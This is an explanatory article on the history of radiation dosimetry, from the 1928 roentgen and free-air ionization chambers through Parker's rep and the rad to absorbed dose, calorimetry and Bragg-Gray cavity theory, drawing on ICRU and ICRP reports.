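# From Exposure to Absorbed and Equivalent Dose: How the Measure of Radiation Changed

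## Ionizing radiation and the harm it does

Ionizing radiation is radiation with enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms. X-rays, gamma rays and the particles that radioactive materials give off all do this, which can injure living tissue. Radiation dosimetry is the measurement of how much radiation a body or an object has received. The quantity it measures has changed several times since the roentgen became the first international unit in 1928. The roentgen measures the electric charge that X-rays free in air. In 1953 physicists added a measure of the energy that radiation leaves in any material, including tissue. A measure introduced in 1962 multiplies this energy by a factor for the type of radiation, because some types do far more biological harm than others. The measures regulators use today also average the dose over whole organs and account for how much each organ contributes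 to the total harm.

Two international commissions did most of this work. The International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements (ICRU), which began in 1925 as the X-ray unit committee of the International Congress of Radiology, defines radiation quantities and units. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which the same congress founded in 1928, recommends how to protect people. The National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), which began as a national committee in 1929 and became the NCRP in 1964, gives similar advice in the United States.

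### Ionization and the main radiations

An atom is electrically neutral because the positive charge of its nucleus balances the negative charge of its electrons. Ionization removes an electron and leaves a positively charged ion. Microwaves and ultraviolet light deliver energy in portions too small to eject an electron from a molecule, so ATSDR, the US agency for toxic substances, classifies them as non-ionizing.

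Radiation can damage DNA directly by removing an electron and breaking a chemical bond. It also ionizes the water in a cell, producing reactive fragments called free radicals that attack DNA. Ordinary metabolism produces free radicals all the time, and a central question in the US National Research Council's review *Health Risks from Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (2006) is whether a low dose of radiation adds anything distinctive to that background. Radiation damage is distinctive partly because the ionizations occur along tracks, sometimes very close together, while metabolic damage is scattered about the cell.

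Physicists measure the energy of radiation in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses a potential difference of one volt. A thousand electronvolts make a keV, and a million make an MeV.

X-rays and gamma rays are both photons, packets of electromagnetic energy, and both can pass through a human body. They differ mainly in where they come from. An X-ray tube makes X-rays by slowing fast electrons in metal, so a tube running at 200 kilovolts produces photons of up to 200 keV, with an average of about a third of that. Gamma rays come from atomic nuclei, mostly with energies up to a few MeV.

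Beta particles are electrons, or their positively charged counterparts, positrons, emitted by decaying nuclei. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, gives their range as less than a thousandth of a millimetre to several millimetres. According to the National Research Council's *Assessment of the Scientific Information for the Radiation Exposure Screening and Education* (2005), the most energetic ones can travel several centimetres in tissue. Alpha particles are far heavier, with two protons, two neutrons and a double positive charge. They stop after 3 to 5 centimetres of air or 30 to 50 micrometres of tissue.

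Alpha particles do not get through skin, so an alpha emitter does little harm outside the body but can do a great deal inside it. Uranium miners breathed in the decay products of radon gas, which settled in their airways and emitted alpha particles into the cells there. Researchers have linked the miners' lung cancers to that dose.

Neutrons carry no charge. They come mainly from nuclear fission, and like photons they usually penetrate deep into the body or pass through it.

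Alpha and beta particles ionize directly, because their charge acts on the electrons of every molecule they pass. Photons and neutrons have no charge and work in two stages. A photon may travel several centimetres through tissue without touching anything. It then gives part or all of its energy to one electron, and that electron does nearly all the ionizing that follows. Which process hands over the energy depends on how much the photon has:

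- Below about 0.1 MeV the photoelectric process dominates in tissue. An inner electron of an atom takes most of the energy and the photon vanishes.
- Between about 0.5 and 3.5 MeV Compton scattering is the most probable event. The photon knocks an electron loose and goes on with less energy, often to scatter again.
- Above 1.02 MeV a photon that meets a nucleus can turn into an electron and a positron.

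Neutrons collide with atomic nuclei instead. Tissue is mostly water, so they often hit a hydrogen nucleus, which flies off as a fast proton and ionizes molecules along its path.

### How densely each radiation ionizes

Since charged particles do the ionizing in every case, one property of those particles can describe how closely packed the ionizations are. ICRP (2007), in the general recommendations that still govern the field's vocabulary, defines linear energy transfer (LET) as the mean energy d*E* that a charged particle loses in collisions with electrons, divided by the distance d*l* over which it loses it:

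*L* = d*E* / d*l*

Linear energy transfer (LET) is usually measured in keV per micrometre. Electrons set moving by cobalt-60 gamma rays have an average LET of about 0.25 keV per micrometre, according to the National Research Council's 2006 review. A 2 MeV alpha particle has an LET of about 180, some 700 times as high.

The DNA double helix is about 2 nanometres wide. Over that distance the electron loses half an electronvolt on average, and ionizing a water molecule takes more than ten, so most such electrons cross the helix and leave it intact. The alpha particle loses about 360 electronvolts over the same distance. That is enough to cause a cluster of ionizations, and cells repair clustered damage less reliably than isolated breaks.

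X-rays, gamma rays and beta particles are sparsely ionizing, or low-LET, radiation. Alpha particles are densely ionizing, or high-LET. Neutrons are also high-LET because they set protons and heavier nuclei moving, and these ionize densely. How densely a particle ionizes depends on its speed as well as its type. A proton of moderate energy ionizes densely, but the very fast protons that reach airliners and spacecraft ionize sparsely.

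LET is an average, and its value depends heavily on how the average is taken. For cobalt-60 gamma rays, the National Research Council's committee quoted two values from the same ICRU data, both of which treat the more energetic secondary electrons as separate tracks. The LET is 0.23 keV per micrometre when averaged along the length of the tracks, but 5.5 keV per micrometre when each stretch of track is weighted by the energy deposited there. The second value is higher because even a sparsely ionizing beam leaves much of its energy in small dense patches. A single LET value is therefore useful for labelling a type of radiation, but it is a rather crude description of what happens inside a cell.

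Denser ionization generally does more harm for the same energy. Radiobiologists express the difference as relative biological effectiveness (RBE), the ratio of the doses of two radiations that produce the same effect.

### Tissue reactions and stochastic effects

A cell damaged by radiation may repair itself, die, or survive with altered DNA. Dead cells and altered cells lead to different illnesses, and the ICRP has based its system of protection on that difference since 1977.

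Tissue reactions occur when many cells die or fail. Most tissues can lose some cells without visible effect, so injury appears only above a threshold dose and worsens as the dose increases. Skin burns are one example, and physicians saw them soon after X-rays were discovered. Wilhelm Röntgen submitted his first paper on X-rays in December 1895, and Hamada and Fujimichi (2014), in *Classification of radiation effects for dose limitation purposes*, date the first reported case of dermatitis of the hand to January 1896. In 1928, the committee that later became the ICRP issued its first recommendations, which listed injuries to the superficial tissues, derangements of internal organs and changes in the blood as the known effects to guard against.

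Stochastic effects begin when a cell survives with altered DNA. They are called stochastic, or random, because a larger dose makes the illness more likely but not more severe. The ICRP recognises two such effects, cancer (including leukaemia) and heritable disease in the children of irradiated people. The evidence for heritable effects comes from animals, and studies of human offspring have not detected them.

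This kind of harm took much longer to recognise. Doctors reported skin cancer in X-ray workers from 1902, but the 1950 recommendations were the first to list malignant tumours and genetic effects among the effects to consider. By 1954 the ICRP had evidence of excess cancers among American radiologists and the first sign of excess leukaemia among the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Support for a safe threshold weakened, though nobody could show whether one existed for such effects, and the commission advised keeping every dose as low as possible.

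Radiation protection is still based on the assumption that at low doses the risk rises in proportion to the dose. This is a cautious working rule, and nobody has measured the risk at the lowest doses. Hamada and Fujimichi cite an estimate that exposing the Japanese population to half a sievert (the unit of dose weighted for harm) would raise the share who die of cancer from 20 to 22 per cent. Among a thousand people, that means 220 cancer deaths instead of 200, and examining the patients could not show which 20 the radiation had caused.

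The ICRP has renamed the threshold injuries twice. In 1977 it called them "non-stochastic" effects. In its 1990 recommendations it switched to "deterministic" because the killing of any single cell is itself random. It adopted the present name because, as it explained in a later publication on these injuries, treatment after irradiation can modify many of them, so the dose alone does not determine the outcome.

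The threshold is also partly a convention. Since 2007 it has meant the dose that produces the effect in 1 per cent of the people who receive it. For cataract, the clouding of the eye's lens, the ICRP's threshold was 15 sieverts in 1977, was still above 8 gray (joules absorbed per kilogram) until 2011, and has been 0.5 gray since. By 2011, studies of the atomic-bomb survivors had found no detectable threshold for cataract. Conversely, bone cancer is by definition a stochastic effect, but in the same survivors it fits a threshold of 0.85 gray.

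Hamada and Fujimichi conclude that the boundary has become vague, and they suggest sorting effects by whether they threaten life. These exceptions blur the boundary but are weak grounds for abandoning it. The estimate of the bone-cancer threshold is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 0.12 to 1.85 gray. A study can fail to detect a threshold for cataract even if one exists, and the ICRP kept cataract among the tissue reactions because it had no direct evidence that a single damaged lens cell could cause it.

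A measure of radiation that tracks burns well may track cancer badly. The ICRP chose its present weighting factors to match stochastic effects, such as cancer, at low doses. Pradhan (2007), in *Evolution of dosimetric quantities of International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP)*, therefore recommends using absorbed dose in gray, not weighted dose in sieverts, for the high doses that cause tissue reactions. For densely ionizing radiation, he also recommends applying a suitable RBE and stating it.

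### Quantities and units

A quantity is a property that can be measured, and a unit is the agreed amount used to express it. Length is a quantity, and the metre and the foot are units of length. Changing the unit only rescales the numbers. When the ICRP replaced the rad with the gray in the late 1970s, every figure for absorbed dose became a hundred times smaller but described the same energy per kilogram.

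A change of quantity is more serious, because no fixed factor converts the old numbers into the new ones. Hamada and Fujimichi point out that no simple formula converts roentgens into rads, since the roentgen measures charge freed in air and the rad measures energy absorbed in a material. For simplicity, they treat the two units as equal when comparing dose limits from different decades.

The unit does not always identify the quantity. The gray and the sievert both equal one joule per kilogram, because the weighting factors used to convert absorbed dose in grays to doses in sieverts are pure numbers. Dose equivalent, equivalent dose and effective dose are all measured in sieverts, so a figure of "5 millisieverts" is incomplete unless the quantity is named. In ordinary use, and in much of the ICRP's own writing, "exposure" means being irradiated, but as the name of a quantity it means only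 the charge that X-rays or gamma rays free in air.

The years in the table follow the ICRP's account of its own history, and the conversions are Pradhan's. The roentgen goes back to 1928, but Pradhan dates its adoption to 1937, when the ICRU amended the unit's definition and first used the word "dose" officially. The rem is also older than the quantity beside it in the table, since the ICRU had used the unit from 1956 for a forerunner of dose equivalent. The old units remain common in the United States.

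| Quantity | What it counts | Old unit | Present unit | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Electric charge that X-rays or gamma rays free per kilogram of air | roentgen (R) | coulomb per kilogram; 1 R = 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ C/kg | 1928 |
| Absorbed dose | Energy imparted per kilogram of any material | rad | gray (Gy); 1 Gy = 100 rad | 1953 |
| Dose equivalent | Absorbed dose at a point in tissue, times a quality factor for the radiation | rem | sievert (Sv); 1 Sv = 100 rem | 1962 |
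| Equivalent dose | Mean absorbed dose in an organ, times a radiation weighting factor | rem | sievert | 1991 |
| Effective dose | Sum of the equivalent doses to the organs, each weighted for its share of the total harm | rem | sievert | 1977 as "effective dose equivalent"; present form 1991 |

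## Exposure, the charge that X-rays free in air

Before 1928, doctors judged X-ray doses by the colour change of a chemical pastille, the blackening of photographic paper or the reddening of the patient's skin, as Mould (2016) recounts in *Time-Line of the Evolution to the End of the 20th Century*. X-rays make air conduct electricity by freeing charge in it, and physicists already knew that measuring this charge was a better way to tell how much radiation had passed. In 1908 the French physicist Paul Villard outlined a unit based on the charge freed in a cubic centimetre of air.

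By the 1920s several countries had units of this kind, but they differed in size. *The skin dose of pelvic radiographs since 1896* (Kemerink, Kütterer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the unit Germany adopted in 1924 was 6.5 per cent larger than the later international unit. A French unit with the same name was less than half the size of the German one. A radiologist who read about a successful treatment abroad could not be sure how much radiation the patient had received. Taylor (1958), in *History of the International Commission on Radiological Units and Measurements (ICRU)*, gives the lack of an accepted unit for X-ray and radium treatment as the main reason for founding the commission in 1925.

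### The unit adopted in 1928

About forty members of the committee met in Stockholm in 1928 and adopted the roentgen, with the symbol r. One roentgen was the quantity of X-radiation that frees one electrostatic unit of charge in one cubic centimetre of air at 0 °C and 76 centimetres of mercury. The electrostatic unit (esu) is an old unit of charge equal to 3.336 × 10⁻¹⁰ coulombs, or the charge on about two billion electrons. One roentgen therefore produces about two billion pairs of ions in each cubic centimetre of air.

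The resolution also set conditions for the measurement, including full use of the secondary electrons, which photons knock out of atoms. Each ion pair takes about 34 electronvolts to produce, so a 50 keV electron produces about 1,500 pairs before it stops. Counting all those ions requires letting the electron travel its whole path in air.

The experimenter also had to avoid the "wall effect", in which chamber walls close to the beam stop some electrons early and release others of their own. Finally, the experimenter had to measure the charge at "saturation current", using a voltage high enough to collect practically all the ions before they recombined.

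### How a free-air chamber measures roentgens

National laboratories met these conditions with the free-air ionization chamber, in which the electrons cross only air. Lauriston Taylor, who later chaired the ICRU and wrote its history, joined the US National Bureau of Standards in 1927. According to Physics Today's *Lauriston Sale Taylor*, he designed a free-air chamber there as the national standard for X-rays up to 200 kilovolts. Britain's National Physical Laboratory developed its own between 1928 and 1930. The National Bureau of Standards' *Design of Free-Air Ionization Chambers*, a 1957 handbook by Harold Wyckoff and Frank Attix, explains how these chambers work and what causes their errors.

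The chamber is a lead-shielded box. A hole in the front, usually about 1 centimetre across, goes through a disk of gold, lead or tungsten alloy and admits a beam of known area. The beam passes between two parallel metal plates without touching either. A high voltage between the plates pulls the ions out of the air, and an electrometer measures the charge that reaches the collector, the middle section of one plate.

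The measurement also requires knowing exactly which air the ions came from. Guard plates on either side of the collector and wires around the edge of the gap keep the electric field lines straight, so the collector receives ions only from the air directly opposite it. The collecting volume is the area of the hole multiplied by the length of the collector. The beam widens beyond the hole, but it weakens in the same proportion, so the area of the hole is still the right one to use.

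The measurement takes careful engineering. If a collector 10 centimetres long is 0.025 millimetres out of line with the guard plates, the reading changes by about 0.1 per cent. In one experimental chamber, a small voltage difference between the surfaces of the aluminium plates caused an error of several tenths of a per cent, which disappeared when the Bureau coated the plates with graphite.

Some electrons that start opposite the collector cross into the air opposite a guard plate, where the electrometer does not measure the ions they make. Others cross in the opposite direction and add ions to the measurement. In a uniform beam the gains balance the losses, a condition physicists call electronic equilibrium. Under the definition, the ions to count are those made by electrons that start in a given mass of air, but the ICRU explained in its 1956 report that accurate measurements count the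 ions that form in that mass. The measurement relies on equilibrium to make the two numbers equal.

Equilibrium needs some distance to build up. As more material is placed around a small volume of gas, the ionization in the gas first rises, because more electrons reach it from outside. It levels off once the material is about as thick as the electrons' range, and finally falls because the material weakens the beam. In a free-air chamber the surrounding material is air, so the hole must be well in front of the collector. The Bureau found that this distance had to be at least 25 centimetres for a tube running at 450 kilovolts and 40 centimetres at 500 kilovolts. Using 29.5 centimetres at 500 kilovolts would cause an error of about 0.3 per cent.

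The plates must also be far enough from the beam for electrons flying sideways to stop in the air. Widening the gap adds a small error, because some photons scatter out of the beam and free electrons elsewhere in the chamber, and the ions from those electrons should not count. Within 20 centimetres of the beam, these ions add 0.4 to 0.8 per cent to the reading, depending on the tube voltage, which partly offsets the loss from electrons that hit the plates.

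The experimenter then raises the voltage until nearly all the ions reach the plates. The current climbs steeply at first, then flattens out just short of its full value. The Bureau proposed that halving the voltage should reduce the current by no more than 0.1 per cent. The experimenter then adds the observed drop to the reading to get the full current. A field of 250 volts per centimetre was enough for beams of up to about 50 roentgens a minute.

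The last step is to correct for the weather. Warm air or air at low pressure contains fewer molecules per cubic centimetre, so the same beam frees less charge in it. The number *n* of standard cubic centimetres of air in a volume *V* is

*n* = (273.2 / *T*) × (*P* / 760) × *V*

where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *P* is the pressure in millimetres of mercury. Dividing the charge in electrostatic units by *n* gives the number of roentgens in the collecting volume. A further small correction, for the X-rays that the air absorbs on the way, gives the figure at the hole.

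For example, a hole 1 centimetre across and a collector 10 centimetres long define a volume of 7.85 cubic centimetres. The air in this volume at 20 °C and normal pressure would fill 7.32 cubic centimetres at 0 °C. If the beam delivers 50 roentgens a minute, the collector receives 366 electrostatic units of charge a minute, a current of about two billionths of an ampere.

Laboratories in different countries could now compare their results. The German physicist Hermann Behnken used a small portable chamber to compare national standards in 1928, and Taylor did the same with a portable primary standard in 1931. Taylor writes that this led to the first substantial agreement on the basic features of such standards. By 1957, chambers at the larger national laboratories agreed to within about 0.5 per cent once the corrections were made.

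Few hospitals had a free-air chamber. Most used small portable instruments, which a standards laboratory calibrated by placing each one where the hole of its free-air chamber had been. The physicist Herbert Parker did build a free-air chamber at a Seattle hospital around 1937, and Oak Ridge Associated Universities (ORAU) has photographs of it. ORAU's *Herb Parker's Free Air Ionization Chamber for X-Ray Measurements* says that this type of instrument seems to be in every textbook but is rare in practice.

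### Why air was a sensible choice

Charge was much easier to measure than the energy absorbed in a patient. The ICRU's *Radiation Quantities and Units* (1962) describes the roentgen as the best quantitative measure of medium-energy X-rays possible with the techniques of 1928.

Air also absorbs X-rays in much the same way as soft tissue. The photoelectric effect, which dominates at low energies, becomes much more likely as the atomic number of the material rises. Air is mostly nitrogen and oxygen, elements 7 and 8, and soft tissue is mostly oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, so their effective atomic numbers (the single value that represents a mixture in such calculations) are close. Two X-ray beams of different energies that free the same charge in air therefore deposit roughly the same energy in muscle.

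This meant that a radiologist could change to a different X-ray tube, give the same number of roentgens and expect about the same effect. The ICRU claimed only that this held approximately for the X-ray energies available at the time. The match is also much poorer for bone, which absorbs more energy per roentgen from low-energy X-rays because its calcium and phosphorus have higher atomic numbers.

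### The redefinition of 1937

By 1937 X-ray machines had reached a million volts, and radiologists also wanted to measure the gamma rays of radium in roentgens. The 1928 wording described conditions inside a chamber, and Taylor calls it "more a definition of a device than a physical quantity". At its Chicago meeting, the committee redefined one roentgen as the quantity of X-rays or gamma rays for which the "associated corpuscular emission" from 0.001293 grams of air produces, in air, ions carrying one electrostatic unit of charge of either sign.

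The corpuscular emission is the electrons that the photons set free. The size of the unit stayed the same, because 0.001293 grams is the mass of a cubic centimetre of dry air at 0 °C and normal pressure. The new wording no longer mentioned the chamber walls, the saturation current, the temperature or the pressure. It also separated the air where the electrons start from the air where they produce their ions, a distinction the 1928 wording had left unclear.

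The committee also created a problem by ruling that measurements of "radiation quantity" should be expressed in roentgens. Physicists would normally take the quantity of radiation in a beam to mean something like the energy it carries, which the roentgen does not measure. The fraction of a beam's energy that air absorbs depends on the photon energy, so two beams carrying the same energy can give quite different readings in roentgens. The committee called the roentgen a unit of "quantity or dose", although the roentgen did not measure the energy a patient received either.

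Taylor says these inconsistencies made little difference to ordinary clinical measurements but troubled the ICRU for many years. In 1953 the commission defined "quantity of radiation" as the energy passing through unit area, partly to distinguish it from the roentgen. Dutch and British members proposed changing the definition of the roentgen as well. The commission accepted that their proposals were valid but left the definition alone because it feared radiologists would think their unit was being changed. Some members also expected the new absorbed dose to make the roentgen less important.

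### What exposure could not measure

Exposure applies only to photons. Beta particles, alpha particles and neutrons also ionize air, but neither the 1928 nor the 1937 definition covered them. In 1956 the ICRU chose wording that would have allowed the quantity to be extended to other radiations. Its 1962 definition ruled this out by counting only electrons freed by photons. A hospital that treated patients with radium and a laboratory that worked with neutrons therefore needed another quantity to compare their doses.

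Exposure also describes only what a beam does to air. It can be stated for a point inside a patient or a tank of water, where it means the charge that the radiation would free in a small amount of air placed there. But muscle and bone at that point would absorb different amounts of energy for the same exposure. To calculate the absorbed energy from the exposure, a physicist has to know the photon energies and the composition of the tissue.

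The measurement also fails at high energies. An electron of a few MeV travels several metres or more in air, and the beam weakens noticeably over that distance. Electrons entering the collecting volume come from upstream, where the beam is stronger, so they outnumber those that leave, and the measured charge differs from the charge in the definition.

In its 1956 report the ICRU set 3 MeV as the practical upper limit for using the roentgen, but admitted the figure was arbitrary. It had no firm recommendation for how to state the output of a radiation source above that energy. By 1962 the ICRU was also warning that exposure was hard to measure below a few keV, where a short path through air absorbs much of the beam.

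Gamma rays were hard to measure in free-air chambers even at energies well below 3 MeV. Twenty years after the committee extended the roentgen to gamma rays, the Bureau's handbook still covered these chambers only up to 500 kilovolts. Measuring the gamma rays of cobalt-60, which average 1.25 MeV, would require very widely spaced plates or compressed air. Laboratories therefore use cavity chambers, small hollow chambers whose solid walls supply the electrons that would otherwise come from many metres of air. They then have to calculate how the ionization inside relates to exposure.

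Free-air chambers and cavity chambers are still used for different kinds of radiation. Lamperti and O'Brien, in *Calibration of X-Ray and Gamma-Ray Measuring Instruments* (2001), describe four free-air chambers that serve as US standards for X-ray tubes running at 10 to 300 kilovolts, and graphite cavity chambers for the gamma rays of caesium-137 and cobalt-60. The first limits on workers' exposure were set in roentgens, so the unit's restrictions also applied in radiation protection.

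### The 1962 diagnosis and definition

In 1958 the ICRU set up a committee to review its quantities and units. It told the members to put consistency and rigour ahead of the history of the subject, and allowed them to reject any existing quantity or unit that got in the way. According to the resulting 1962 report, the most serious source of confusion about the roentgen was "the failure to define adequately the radiation quantity" that the unit measured.

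The committee published the 1928 definition under the title "International X-ray Unit of Intensity", but the text defined a quantity of X-radiation. In 1931 it decided that intensity should be expressed in roentgens per second. The 1937 definition referred to "quantity or dose". Because the quantity had no settled name, people used the word "roentgen" to convey both what they had measured and how much, which a unit does not usually do in the rest of physics.

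The 1928 committee still had good reasons for its choice. Radiologists could reproduce the unit in any country, and the vague wording had not stopped them from using it for X-rays of ordinary energies. The 1962 report quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell's view that too much rigour too early can hold back a new subject, though standards must tighten later.

The ICRU now named the quantity exposure, dropping the word "dose", and defined it as

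*X* = Δ*Q* / Δ*m*

Here Δ*m* is the mass of a small volume of air. Δ*Q* is the total charge on the ions of one sign produced in air when all the electrons (including positrons) that photons free in that volume have completely stopped in air. The ions may form well outside the volume, because the definition restricts only where the electrons start.

The definition excludes the small contribution from ions produced when air absorbs X-rays that fast electrons emit as they slow down. This contribution matters only at high energies.

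The symbol Δ also means that the volume must be small enough that shrinking it further would not noticeably change the ratio of charge to mass, yet large enough for many photons to interact in it. With too few interactions, chance variations between measurements would obscure the result.

Exposure could now be expressed in coulombs per kilogram without using the roentgen. The ICRU kept the roentgen as a special unit for exposure alone. Scientific bodies wanted capital letters for units named after people, so the ICRU also changed the symbol from r to R, "with considerable reluctance and some misgivings".

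The modern value of the roentgen follows from the original definition. One electrostatic unit is 3.33564 × 10⁻¹⁰ coulombs, and a cubic centimetre of dry air at 0 °C and normal pressure has a mass of 0.001293 grams, or 1.293 × 10⁻⁶ kilograms. Dividing the charge by the mass gives

1 R = (3.33564 × 10⁻¹⁰ C) / (1.293 × 10⁻⁶ kg) = 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ C/kg

The exact quotient is 2.5798 × 10⁻⁴. Rounding it to 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ changes the unit by about one part in ten thousand, far less than the 0.5 per cent by which the best free-air chambers of the 1950s disagreed. Lamperti and O'Brien treat the rounded figure as the exact value of the roentgen.

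The ICRU kept exposure because it was convenient for X-rays and gamma rays. In the same report it encouraged radiologists to use absorbed dose more, because it considered absorbed dose the physical quantity most closely related to biological effects.

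## Absorbed dose, the energy taken up per kilogram

The roentgen does not apply to neutrons or alpha particles, and it becomes unreliable for photons above about 3 MeV. By the early 1950s hospitals and laboratories were working with all of these, and the National Bureau of Standards had issued safety rules for accelerators of up to 100 MeV. Taylor gives two reasons for adopting a new unit. Radiation had reached energies that nobody in the 1930s had dreamed of, and a unit of energy per gram would work for beta particles, alpha particles and neutrons as well as X-rays.

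### Parker's rep

Physicists who studied neutrons met the problem first. In 1937 Louis Harold Gray, a physicist at Mount Vernon Hospital near London, built a neutron generator at the hospital and used it to study how neutrons affect living tissue. In 1940 he and his colleagues William Mayneord and John Read proposed a unit called the gram roentgen, the amount of neutron radiation that gives a volume of tissue as much energy as one roentgen gives the same volume of water.

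The wartime atomic project made the problem urgent. Before the war, as Eisenbud recounts in *Herbert M. Parker*, the world had extracted little more than a kilogram of radium, and work with it had killed more than a hundred people. The project was about to handle the radioactive equivalent of hundreds of tons of radium. Parker, who had built the free-air chamber in Seattle, joined the project's Chicago laboratory in 1942, set up the radiation safety programme at Oak Ridge in 1943 and moved to the plutonium works at Hanford in 1944. Workers at these sites could receive gamma rays, beta particles, alpha particles and neutrons, and Parker needed a way to measure them all on one scale.

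Parker introduced the rep, short for "roentgen equivalent physical", in 1945. One rep of any radiation left the same energy in a gram of tissue as one roentgen of gamma rays. He put this energy at 83 ergs, an erg being a ten-millionth of a joule. He multiplied the dose in rep by a factor for the type of radiation to get the dose in another unit, the rem.

The rep's weakness was that its size depended on a measurement. To calculate how much energy one roentgen delivers, a physicist has to know how much energy it takes to make an ion pair in air. At 32.5 electronvolts per pair, one roentgen leaves about 84 ergs in a gram of air, close to Parker's number. At 34 electronvolts, the figure the ICRU recommended in 1956, it leaves about 88. Water and soft tissue absorb somewhat more than air, and in 1952 the Bureau raised the rep to 93 ergs to match Gray's value for hard gamma rays in water.

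A report of 100 rep could therefore mean 8,300 or 9,300 ergs per gram, depending on when and where its author worked. The textbook *Atomic Medicine* gives a wider range, from about 80 to 100 ergs per gram for one rep.

### From the 1950 recommendation to the rad

The ICRU took up the question in London in 1950, at its first meeting since 1937. American and British committees had spent a year or two working out how to apply energy measurements to radiology and had circulated their ideas in advance, so the members agreed fairly easily. *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*, a 1951 National Bureau of Standards handbook, also prints the ICRU's recommendation that dose be expressed as the energy absorbed per unit mass, in ergs per gram, "at the place of interest" when relating any ionizing radiation to its biological effects.

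The commission wanted a new unit, according to the handbook's preface, because the roentgen had grown out of the technique for measuring it. As techniques advanced, the commission had made "an embarrassing number of revisions" in 25 years. A unit based on energy would not need changing whenever somebody invented a new machine. The commission also acknowledged that nobody could yet measure directly in the new unit. The obvious method was to measure the heat that radiation produces, but the commission considered this "not usually practicable". Hospitals would have to keep measuring ionization and calculate the energy from it, and the commission asked for tables of the constants they would need.

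The ICRU did not name a unit until its Copenhagen meeting in 1953, when it called the quantity absorbed dose and its unit the rad, equal to 100 ergs per gram of any material. Unlike the rep, the rad was a fixed amount of energy per gram, so a better measurement of the roentgen could not change it.

The number 100 was practical as well as round. One roentgen of the X-rays that most hospitals used leaves about 95 ergs in a gram of soft tissue, so a radiologist used to prescribing 200 roentgens could think of it as roughly 200 rads. In its 1962 report, the ICRU said that this had helped doctors and biologists accept the new quantity, because they could carry over their experience with the old one. The two numbers were close "in many situations" but differed greatly in bone.

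The ICRU kept the roentgen unchanged for clinicians because most of their patients were still receiving X-rays and gamma rays of moderate energy. By 1956 it wanted to call the quantity measured in roentgens "exposure", to avoid confusion with absorbed dose. According to ICRU (1957), some members of the ICRP preferred a name containing the word "dose", because existing laws and regulations used it. The two commissions settled on "exposure dose", which remained in use until 1962.

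For three years after the Copenhagen meeting, users lacked the data to work in rads, and the ICRU conceded that it had not explained the new quantity properly. Its 1956 report supplied the data in tables.

In 1975 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, which governs the metric system, named the joule per kilogram the gray, after Louis Harold Gray. One gray equals 100 rad.

### The definition

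In modern notation, absorbed dose is

*D* = d*ε* / d*m*

where d*ε* is the mean energy that ionizing radiation imparts to a small piece of matter and d*m* is the mass of that piece.

The energy imparted to a piece of matter is the energy that ionizing particles carry in, minus the energy they carry out and any energy converted to mass inside. Suppose a 1.25 MeV photon enters a cubic millimetre of tissue, scatters once and leaves with 0.85 MeV, having given 0.40 MeV to an electron. If the electron escapes with 0.10 MeV, the tissue has received 0.30 MeV. The correction for mass matters when a photon turns into an electron and a positron, which converts 1.02 MeV to mass. That energy does not count as imparted unless the positron later meets an electron inside the same piece of matter and the matter absorbs the energy released.

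An earlier wording referred to energy "retained by matter and made locally available". The ICRU replaced it in 1962 because the balance of energy in and out specifies exactly what to count without listing every way matter can take up energy. The commission also warned against equating the energy imparted with heat, because some of it changes chemical bonds and heat can spread away from where the radiation deposited the energy.

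Absorbed dose applies to any ionizing radiation and any material, so a figure in rads or grays is incomplete unless the reader knows the material. The ICRU suggested the phrase "tissue rad" where the material might be in doubt.

In the same report the ICRU defined a closely related quantity, kerma (from "kinetic energy released in material"). Kerma is the energy that photons or neutrons transfer to charged particles in a small mass, divided by that mass. It counts the energy where the charged particles are set in motion, while absorbed dose counts it where they deposit it. The two are nearly equal when charged particles carry as much energy into the mass as out of it. Standards laboratories now usually calibrate X-ray instruments in air kerma instead of exposure.

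### Calorimetry

The most direct way to measure absorbed dose is to measure the rise in temperature as the energy turns into heat. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4,190 joules. One gray is one joule per kilogram, so it warms water by about 0.24 millikelvin.

To measure the dose to within half a per cent, a laboratory must therefore detect a change of about a millionth of a degree for each gray delivered, while keeping heat from leaking in or out. Graphite is easier to work with because it needs only about a sixth as much energy as water to warm by the same amount, so one gray raises its temperature by about 1.4 millikelvin. The physicist then has to convert the result from graphite to water or tissue.

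Calorimetry can serve as a standard for the intense beams of radiotherapy, but it is useless for monitoring workers' doses. In 1950 the ICRP recommended a weekly limit of 0.3 roentgen in the blood-forming organs, about 3 milligray. Even if delivered all at once, that dose would warm the tissue by less than a millionth of a degree.

### The Bragg–Gray cavity

Ionization is far easier to detect, because a gray of radiation produces a charge in a thimbleful of air that an ordinary electrometer can read. The difficulty is calculating the energy absorbed by the surrounding material from the charge in the air. Gray published a method for this in 1936, building on earlier work by William Bragg, and it is still the basis of most dose measurements in hospitals.

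When a gamma-ray beam passes through a block of tissue-like plastic with a tiny air bubble inside, photons knock electrons loose throughout the plastic, and some of these electrons cross the bubble. If the bubble is much smaller than the distance the electrons can travel, it hardly disturbs them, and photons rarely interact with the air. The same stream of electrons then passes through the air and the plastic next to it. The energy each absorbs per gram differs only because a gram of plastic slows electrons more than a gram of air does.

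The absorbed dose in the plastic is therefore

*D* = (*Q* / *m*) × (*W* / *e*) × *s*

*Q* is the charge of one sign freed in the air, and *m* is the mass of the air. *W* / *e* is the mean energy needed to produce an ion pair divided by the charge of the electron. It converts charge into energy, and its value for dry air is 33.97 joules per coulomb. The factor *s* is the stopping-power ratio, the energy that electrons lose per gram per square centimetre of the plastic divided by the same quantity for air.

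Suppose the bubble holds one cubic centimetre of air at 0 °C and normal pressure, with a mass of 1.293 × 10⁻⁶ kilograms, and the electrometer collects 10 nanocoulombs. Dividing the charge by the mass gives 0.00773 coulombs per kilogram, and multiplying that by 33.97 gives an absorbed dose of 0.263 Gy in the air. For cobalt-60 gamma rays the ratio *s* of soft tissue to air is about 1.13, so the absorbed dose in the tissue-like wall is about 0.30 Gy.

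Every step after the charge reading relies on data from other sources. The best values of *W* came, directly or indirectly, from calorimetry. The ICRU put the uncertainty in stopping-power ratios at about 1 per cent in 1956. When it adopted better data a few years later, the ratios for light elements changed by 1 to 2 per cent.

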